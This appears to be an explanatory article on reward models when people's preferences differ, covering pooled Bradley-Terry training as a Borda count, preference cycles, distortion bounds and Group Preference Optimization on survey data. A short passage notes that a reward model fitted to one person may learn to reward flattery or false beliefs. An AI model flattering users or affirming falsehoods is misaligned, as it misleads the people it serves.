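# Predicting a group's preferences or modelling each user: two ways to build reward models for people who disagree

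## Reward models and the assumption of shared preferences

A reward model scores an AI system's answer by estimating how much people will like it. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better. The developers collect these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer training process today, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results.

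The usual reward model scores responses on a single scale for everybody, although people's preferences differ. Some researchers instead predict what a whole group prefers, and others model each user. A third approach keeps a record of the disagreements and settles them by an explicit rule, such as a vote. There is also a case for keeping the single scale. Each of the three alternatives changes a particular step of the standard method, which works as follows.

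### From judgments to a score

Reward models are trained on judgments, each of which records one preference. Typically a person asks a question, sees two answers and picks one. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. There is no correct choice between them, and a vote for one means only that the voter preferred it; both may be bad. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce the reply to which answer the person preferred before training.

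Much of the research draws on two public collections. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous, randomly assigned models and vote on the answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 of its votes from 2024 and 2025 in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) presented the second collection, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains the ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to 21 language models in 8,011 conversations, and it links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

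To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength: an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r, the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ becomes

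P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give even chances, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing until there is another score to compare it with. (The score also depends on the question, which the formula leaves out for brevity.)

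To produce r, developers take an existing language model and add a small component that converts the model's internal representation of the question and answer into one number. They then train it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the settings that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each judgment is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Training lowers the average penalty, commonly in a single pass through the data, because further passes risk fitting quirks of the sample.

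Several rivals of the standard method depend on the language model's internal representation of a text, called an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. Kirk and colleagues turned the opening message of every PRISM conversation into a list of 768 numbers, compressed each list to 20 numbers, and ran a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring messages. It sorted 70% of the messages into 22 topics and left the rest as outliers. An embedding can also represent a question and an answer jointly. In *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), Zhao, Dang and Grover average the embeddings of all the word fragments in the pair and use the result to predict what a group will prefer. Embeddings are useful here because a model can apply a person's judgment of one text to texts with similar numbers. Dong, Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *When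 Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). For each new question, their system looks up the three most similar questions that the same user has judged before and shows those judgments to a language model as a guide.

A trained reward model can steer a chatbot through reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the chatbot unchanged, but generates n answers to each question and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. Both methods give users more of what the reward model ranks highly, so it matters whose preferences the ranking reflects.

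### Where the user drops out

In the formula, the score depends only on the question and the answer, not on the person who made the choice. This amounts to assuming that everyone judges answers by the same standard, apart from some random error.

The omission starts with the data. Dong and colleagues describe how developers often merge several people's verdicts on the same pair of answers by majority vote, so a 51 to 49 split enters training as the same single choice as a unanimous verdict. In Arena, each prompt receives only one vote. If a developer pools these votes, ignoring who cast them, two people with opposite tastes look like one person who cannot decide. Kirk and colleagues list missing rater IDs among the common gaps in preference datasets. This gap is easy to close in principle because, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences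 with Reward Features*, giving each rater an anonymous number only reveals information the collectors already had.

A pooled reward model is one that developers train on everyone's judgments without regard to who made them. Barreto and colleagues spell out what it estimates. Each rater h has some chance of preferring y to y′, and the pooled model fits the average of those chances:

P(y over y′) = average over raters h of P(y over y′, given h).

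Suppose that six of ten raters choose y 90% of the time and the other four choose it 20% of the time. The average is 62%, which gives y a lead in score of about 0.49. Ten raters who each chose y 62% of the time would produce the same lead, so the score alone doesn't show whether the raters are divided or all mildly prefer y.

To show the effect of this, Barreto and colleagues imagine a game in which a player must pick one of two answers before learning which user will receive it. With the ten raters above, the player does best by always picking y, which satisfies the user in 62% of rounds. A player who learns the user's identity first can give y to the six and y′ to the four, and succeed in 86% of rounds (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8). Mixing the answers at random does not solve the problem, because with a 51 to 49 split, giving the two answers in those proportions leaves every user dissatisfied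 about half the time.

The 86% is a ceiling because the player can reach it only by knowing each user's chances exactly, and a real system has to estimate them from a few judgments. The whole gain comes from the four users who lean the other way. If all ten leaned towards y, some strongly and some barely, knowing which user was which would not improve this choice. The possible gain from abandoning the pooled model therefore depends on how often people fall on opposite sides, not just on how much they vary.

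Averaging also determines whose wishes count, even if no one intends it to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity. Its example is an imaginary assistant for students applying to college, whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant mentions it less after training. The majority gains slightly, while the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. The customers are unrepresentative, but even a perfect sample would fix only part of the problem, because a choice between two answers does not show how much is at stake for the person choosing.

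Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, a pooled reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Economists know the Bradley-Terry formula as the binary logit model, which describes how a person chooses between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when raters differ, the formula also becomes an assumption about social choice.

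### From one model for all to one model per user

A per-user reward model takes the user u as an extra input, so the score for an answer y to a question x becomes r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y). Dong and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. The most radical trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's judgments alone. In theory this would be the best possible arrangement with enough judgments, but few people will supply that many, and new users have supplied none. Other designs share most of what they learn across users. One puts the user's ID in front of the question and trains a single model on everybody's judgments, and another learns an embedding for each user. Barreto and colleagues learn a common set of criteria, which they call reward features, and fit only the weight that each user places on them.

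Group-level models lie between the pooled model and the per-user models. They predict the preferences of a set of people, usually as the percentage who would choose each option. Researchers often define groups by demographics such as country, age or income, but an algorithm can instead find groups in the data by putting together people who judge alike. Zhao and colleagues allow a group to be any collection of people, or even a single person, in which case there is little difference between a group-level model and a per-user one. They tested their method on US demographic groups, on countries and on individual users.

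Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, note that a demographic label identifies the people in a group but not what any of them believes. A group found by an algorithm may predict judgments well without matching any actual community. An estimate for a narrow group, such as one combination of age, gender and religion, may also draw on far fewer respondents than an estimate for an age group.

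Reward models can also preserve disagreement without knowing who disagrees. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts existing methods into those that use information about the raters and those that replace the single score with a distribution of scores. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh of Carnegie Mellon University describe a related approach, which trains a set of reward functions to reproduce the split among the raters. If 62% of raters prefer one of two answers, about 62% of the functions should score that answer higher. The method needs neither rater IDs nor predefined groups, but it doesn't identify which function suits a given user. The developer still has to decide how to use the set, and could, for example, pick a function at random or show the user several answers.

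### Three meanings of pluralism

The aim of most of this work is pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that standard RLHF treats human variation as noise, and distinguish three forms a pluralistic system could take. Later surveys have kept the distinction.

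- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a given viewpoint when someone specifies one, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a particular community.
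- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic system would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. A steerable system instructed to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would base its answer on that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three options, a distributionally pluralistic system would return the options in those proportions.

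Sorensen and colleagues see difficulties with every form. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless list makes weak positions look as credible as strong ones. For steering, someone has to decide which viewpoints to permit, and broad labels reduce people to stereotypes. A system that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

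No type of reward model fits neatly under one form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalised reward models and Group Preference Optimization as steerable pluralism. Yet a model that predicts how answers divide within a named country is both steerable and distributional. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that even a pooled reward model can favour Overton pluralism, to the extent that raters like answers that cover several views.

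Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences define success. They treat personalisation as a related subject. A system can predict one user's preferences accurately without showing how the population disagrees, or represent the population accurately and still give a particular user the wrong answer. A model can also be right about a population and wrong about the groups within it. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. Its forecast of 50% for the population is exactly right, but its forecast for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

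## The case for one reward model for everyone

A developer who trains a single reward model for everyone does not have to decide how to group people or what to do about a user who has given no judgments. Pooling also makes good use of scarce data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback covers a sparse sample of possible comparisons and comes from a small share of eventual users. A reward model therefore has to generalise to new answers, questions and people, and every judgment helps a pooled model do this. A pooled model trained on PRISM could learn from every conversation in the dataset, whereas a model trained on one participant would have about five.

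A single reward model also works without a record of each user's past choices, so the developer need not store one. It scores responses the same way for a first-time visitor as for someone who has used the chatbot for years.

A single reward model also applies the same standard on safety and fact to everyone. A model fitted to one person learns whatever that person rewards, which may include flattery or a false belief. In a pooled model, one person's judgments have little influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly criticise pooling, but they acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

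Their experiments from 2023 also show that pooling doesn't produce a good safety standard by itself. They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of judgments from Anthropic. Some of the judgments record which answer was more helpful and honest, and others record which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. Training only on the harmlessness judgments cut this to 4%, but the resulting model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions. The model trained on both sets blended two different instructions into one standard for everyone, and it failed on 25% of the jailbreaks.

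Pooling has little downside where people agree, and Halpern and colleagues note that it has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated the agreement in the helpfulness judgments by training reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. When they assumed bell-shaped ranges, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores, leaving 11% for everything hidden, including who the rater was. With a more flexible shape, the figure was 63%. Answers account for most of the variation in both estimates, but the gap between the two leaves the real amount of disagreement uncertain.

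### Pooled training as a Borda count

When people do disagree, pooled training works like an election by Borda count. In the original voting rule, every voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for each rival below it. The Borda count of a chatbot's answer y is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival:

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of P(y over z).

By the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, Bradley-Terry training gives one answer a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. Halpern and colleagues, who trace the key step back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, give a short proof. Training adjusts the score r(y) until no further change lowers the penalty. At that point the model's predictions about y are right on average:

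average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y over z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The model can still be wrong about every pair if the errors for each answer cancel out.

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited judgments, picks the pairs at random, and lets each answer take any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

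*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five voters and three colours to show that the majority's favourite can lose when points are awarded by rank. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red wins with 7 points (2 × 2 + 3 × 1), ahead of blue with 6 (3 × 2) and green with 2 (2 × 1).

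Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences, with equal weight on each pair, gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Those scores imply the following predictions:

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first colour | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each colour. The model overrates red against blue by as much as it underrates red against green.

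Red wins only because green is an option. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Adding near-copies of green would widen red's lead, because each copy gives red five more wins and blue only three. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for chatbots, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

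The rule also rewards dishonest voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues observe. If the three blue supporters pretend to like green more than red, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue wins.

Red still has some merit, because every voter ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrow majority support. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, though critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

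### When the majority's choice wins

Blue would beat either of the other colours in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Many voting theorists think a Condorcet winner should always win. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF can violate this principle but works well in practice because developers usually have only one person judge each pair of answers. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label, standard training puts the Condorcet winner first. It also recovers the whole majority ranking, if there is one.

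The condition makes the result weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose a developer asks a separate randomly chosen voter from the colour example about each pair. Red always beats green. Blue has a 60% chance of beating red and a 60% chance of beating green, so it beats both only 36% of the time. Red beats both of the other colours 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each colour wins once and all three tie. Training follows the labels, but the labels often differ from what most voters want. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels.

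They also propose a more robust version for developers who collect several labels per pair. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair, then trains on the results. This ranks each answer by how many others it beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue beats two others, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins. The proof assumes that every rater has ranked all the answers, which takes far more labels than developers usually buy. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who already merge labels by majority vote are in effect using the Copeland rule.

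All these results concern a fixed list of answers whose scores can be adjusted independently. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how the differences between elections and RLHF affect what developers can borrow from voting theory. An important difference is that a real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so adjusting one score also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies the simple case where the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a fixed embedding. Even when every pair is compared equally often, such a model can fail to reproduce the majority ranking. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it can even score one answer below another when every rater prefers the first. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and a better fit on other pairs can outweigh the error on the unanimous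 one.

### When there is no majority ranking

Sometimes the majority's preferences run in a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because red would have to score above blue, blue above green, and green above red. A pooled model should give all three colors the same score, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that in practice the randomness of training would push one slightly ahead.

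Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. With three answers, about 6% of randomly generated mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty, even with only three raters. This theorem is about adding answers, and a large rater pool is not in itself the problem, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the result as an effect of enlarging the pool.

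The theorem assumes that raters draw their rankings at random. Some answers may be more popular than others, but only up to a fixed ratio, so a long list is bound to contain many near-ties. Cycles would be rarer if nearly all raters put correct answers above wrong ones. A cycle among poor answers would also do little harm, since the chatbot should give none of them. But Liu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, the chance that any Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero, so the problem affects the best answers too.

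A more detailed embedding doesn't remove the difficulty. Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's avoidable error into a part caused by an embedding too coarse to tell different answers apart and a part caused by preferences that no single scale can express. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part, but it can expose preference cycles that the coarse embedding hid by giving different answers the same numbers. In their tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

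### How much average utility pooling can lose

A majority vote can also be a poor guide to what is best overall, because it ignores how much each person cares. An alternative standard is average utility, the mean benefit users get from an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because low-income students benefit far more than average from one answer.

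The Borda count reflects how many alternatives a person ranks below an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it. If a student already ranks the grant information first, needing it twice as badly does not raise its score. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, similarly finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. A better method of analysing the same data would not fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons do not always reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

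Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the loss can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves,

taken in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the benefit they could have had. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, choosing y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). The number β expresses how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

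Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning predicts the winner of each pair directly, without giving answers scores, and trains a chatbot whose answers no rival chatbot can beat more than half the time. (Without further constraints, this amounts to a voting rule known as maximal lotteries.) The comparison also depends on whether the developer limits how far training may move the chatbot from its starting version, as developers usually do. The bounds below are for large β:

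| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion with a limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

If each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a ratio of best achievable to actual average utility below about β/2. At β = 5 the precise limit is 2.53, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

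A population like the one in their proof shows why. Suppose that 20% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority's strong preference almost exactly offsets the majority's weak one, and every comparison splits about 50 to 50. The data therefore make all the answers look equally good, even though a has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08.

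RLHF's exponential losses have a different cause. Take three answers, a, b and c, and suppose nearly all the comparisons involve c. Most users value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, but 2.5% of users value b at 1 and the others at 0. With β = 5, a beats c in 3.0% of their comparisons and b beats c in 3.1%, so b gets a slightly higher score than a. This matters if the starting chatbot almost never answers c and the limit on how much training can change it prevents it from learning to. Training then pushes it towards b, although a is worth nearly eight times as much to the average user. Even at a fixed β, the loss can grow without bound if the choice of one answer in a pair affects which answer it is compared with.

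In this example, people mostly judged one answer, while the chatbot mostly gives others. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons match the starting chatbot's own answers. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reported a more favourable result for RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores, and find that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. For a representative range of limits on change, the distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting chatbot's output. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

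This is a good reason to collect comparisons of answers from the chatbot the developer is about to train, rather than reuse judgments of other systems' answers. It is a weaker reason to settle for pooling. Although RLHF comes close to the best guarantee any method can give from anonymous comparisons, that guarantee still allows large losses. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, however, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

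Doing better in the worst case requires more information about each person, such as how long they take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people decide faster when their preferences are stronger, so response times help recover average utility. The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide.

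A second judgment from the same person is another source of information. In the population where every comparison splits 50 to 50, a minority of 20% value a highly. A user who picks a over one rival has about a 40% chance of belonging to that minority, and therefore a 62% chance of picking a over another rival. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of rater a population contains. To use this information, a developer has to record which judgments came from the same person.

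## Predicting a group's preferences from embeddings of its earlier judgments

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses how a group of people divided over some questions to predict how they will divide over another. Zhao and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPO can work from the group's totals for each answer, so the developer doesn't need to know which member chose what.

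Zhao and colleagues designed GPO for a developer who serves many groups and has little data on any of them. Fitting a separate reward model to each group would mean adjusting a large network to a handful of judgments. GPO instead trains one small network on many groups, until it can predict the rest of a group's answers from a few known ones. This kind of training is called meta-learning. To add a new group, the developer needs only some of its answers and doesn't have to train the network further.

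Group totals are also less noisy than individual choices. If a population splits 60 to 40 over a question, a random sample of 100 people typically misses the true shares by about 5 percentage points, while an estimate from one person's choice can only be 100% or 0%. Like a pooled reward model, GPO needs no personal history, so a chatbot can use a group's predicted preferences for a first-time user if the developer knows a group that person belongs to.

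### Two sets of survey answers

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys rather than on ratings of chatbot answers, because multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare predictions with a group's actual answers. They used two datasets from 2023 that other researchers had compiled to find out whose opinions language models express.

The first is OpinionQA, introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and built from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US residents. It contains 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life, with separate results for 60 demographic groups. To test whether a model can imitate a particular group, Santurkar and colleagues selected 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and Zhao and colleagues used the same selection. Each group shares a single trait, such as living in the South,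 voting Republican, being Hindu or having a family income below $30,000.

The second dataset is GlobalOpinionQA, which divides people by country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took its 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Zhao and colleagues used 2,554 of the questions and 14 of the 138 countries, including Nigeria, China, Brazil and New Zealand.

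Both datasets showed that a language model can misjudge a group's opinions when the prompt names the group and asks for a member's answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. Santurkar and colleagues found that naming the group usually helped a little, but the models still imitated some groups better than others. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even when the people it was supposed to imitate disagreed with one another. GPO instead uses the group members' earlier answers and leaves out the group's name.

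### How GPO makes a prediction

If a group's answers to a survey question split 50%, 30% and 20% across three options, GPO turns them into three data points, one for each option. Each data point pairs x, the averaged embedding of the question and the option, with y, the share of the group that chose the option. Only the shares differ between groups that answered the same survey, so the developer computes the embeddings once.

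In each round of training, the program picks one of the training groups at random and randomly divides its data points into a context and a set of targets. The options of one question always stay together, since otherwise the network could work out a missing share from the known shares of the other options. The network receives the context with its shares and the targets without them, and has to predict the missing shares. The number of context points varies between 10 and 100, so that the network learns to predict from different amounts of information.

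Formally, training looks for the network settings θ that maximise

L(θ) = average over groups and context sizes of Σ log p_θ(y_i, given x_i and the context),

where the sum runs over the targets. The more probability the network gives to a group's real shares, the higher L is.

The network produces one raw number for each option, and the softmax function turns the numbers for a question into shares that add up to 100%. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. For example, raw numbers of 0.69, 0.69 and 0 become 40%, 40% and 20%.

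To predict a new group's preferences, the developer supplies some of the group's known answers as context and the remaining questions as targets. The weights of the network and of the language model that supplied the embeddings stay the same. Replacing Nigeria's answers with Japan's is enough to turn a forecast for Nigeria into one for Japan.

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with two changes. Nguyen and Grover (2022) introduced both changes in *Transformer Neural Processes* for the general problem of estimating an unknown function from a few of its values.

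The first change is that GPO drops the codes an ordinary transformer adds to its input items to mark their positions. Those codes are useful for sentences, where word order matters, but the order of a group's survey answers doesn't matter. Fifteen answers can come in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and a network with position codes could make a slightly different forecast for each. Without the codes, however, a network that receives embeddings and shares as separate items can't tell which share belongs to which option. GPO therefore joins each embedding and its share into a single item. For a target, whose share is unknown, it uses zero in place of the share.

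The second change limits which items can influence each other. In a transformer, a step called attention updates each item using information from the others. GPO updates the context items using one another, but updates each target using only the context. If targets could also influence each other, a forecast about immigration would depend on whether the developer also asked for one about guns, and possibly on the order of the questions.

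This assumes that once the context is known, a group's answer to one target question carries no information about its answer to another. Strictly speaking, that is false, because a group that favours gun control more than expected on one question will probably do so on the next. Nguyen and Grover warn that the assumption can be too strong for many problems. Zhao and colleagues tried versions without it and saw no noticeable improvement, which is plausible because the task only requires predicting each question's answer shares correctly.

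### Scoring a predicted split

Santurkar and colleagues devised the alignment score, which measures how close two sets of shares are. For questions whose options have a natural order, such as "a great deal", "some" and "none", it starts from the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving 10% of people by one option costs 0.1 and moving them by two options costs 0.2. The score for a question with N options is

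alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1),

and the score for a survey is the average over its questions. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and GPO predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 from the second option to the first corrects the prediction, so the distance is 0.1. With three options, N − 1 is 2, and the score is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. If GPO instead predicts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a tenth of the group is again misplaced, but by two options instead of one, so the distance is 0.2 and the score is 0.90.

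The options in GlobalOpinionQA often have no natural order, so Zhao and colleagues followed Durmus and colleagues in using the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options. The table gives both scores for the example, using natural logarithms for the Jensen-Shannon distance.

| Predicted shares | Score for ordered options | Score for unordered options |
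|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| One third each | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The last row is a guess made with no information, and it still scores well, so high scores are less impressive than they look. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, report that guessing equal shares for every answer misses the true shares in OpinionQA by an average distance of 0.178. They also resampled the real respondents and found that chance alone produces a distance of 0.031. If they scaled the distance in the same way as the scores in the table, the uninformed guess scores about 0.82 on OpinionQA and a forecaster can hardly expect to beat 0.97, so almost all the difference between a useless method and a good one lies in that range.

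### The experiments of 2023

For the US data, Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the 22 groups and tested it on the rest. They used embeddings from two open language models, and gave GPO 15 context examples with Alpaca 7B and 20 with Llama 2 13B chat. The other methods that learned from a group's answers got the same number of examples.

GPO's alignment scores were on average 7.1% higher than the next best method's. That method fine-tuned the language model itself, across many groups, to make predictions from examples in its prompt. On the country data, GPO led the second-best method by 8.4%. The fine-tuned language model came second or third there, depending on the base model, and took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

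Zhao and colleagues built a separate reward model for each group by adding an output layer to the language model and training it on the group's 15 or 20 examples. These reward models did poorly, worse than language models fine-tuned on the same examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reward models overfitted, learning quirks of the few examples they had. A developer who wants a reward model for each small community can't just use the standard procedure with less data.

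Putting the examples in the prompt of a language model that hadn't been trained for this task also failed. On the US data, the model's predictions were worse than when it had no information about the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt's format was too unlike the models' training text.

Smaller tests show what affects GPO's score. With Alpaca's embeddings, the score on the US groups rose from 0.920 to 0.946 as the share of groups used for training rose from 40% to 80%. Using the embedding of the last word fragment instead of the average embedding lowered the score from 0.946 to 0.903. A standard transformer, which used position codes and based its predictions on earlier ones, scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than GPO.

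Giving GPO a description of the group didn't help either. When Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of the description to every data point, the scores fell slightly, from 0.946 to 0.926 with the most training groups. Their explanation is that the small network has no knowledge of the world, so it can make little use of a description of an unfamiliar group and has to infer everything from the group's answers.

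There are two reasons to discount the headline results somewhat. First, Zhao and colleagues held out groups for testing but not questions, so by the time GPO predicts how Hindus answered a question on climate change, it has trained on other groups' answers to the same question. They didn't compare GPO with a simple baseline that predicts the average of those answers, so we can't tell from their average scores how much of GPO's success comes from adapting to the group. Second, the per-group reward models weren't trained on other groups' answers, which accounts for at least some of their deficit.

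The other reason is that the US groups overlap. A random split can put conservatives among the training groups and Republicans among the test groups, even though many respondents belong to both. The country data doesn't have this problem.

There is some direct evidence that GPO adapts to different groups. In a test on Nigeria, its predictions improved with fewer than ten context examples, while methods trained on Nigeria alone improved slowly as examples were added. On the climate question, GPO correctly raised the share for one option when its context came from Hindu respondents, and kept the shares balanced for college graduates, who were more evenly divided. These are only a few cases, and a comparison with the average over groups would have been more convincing.

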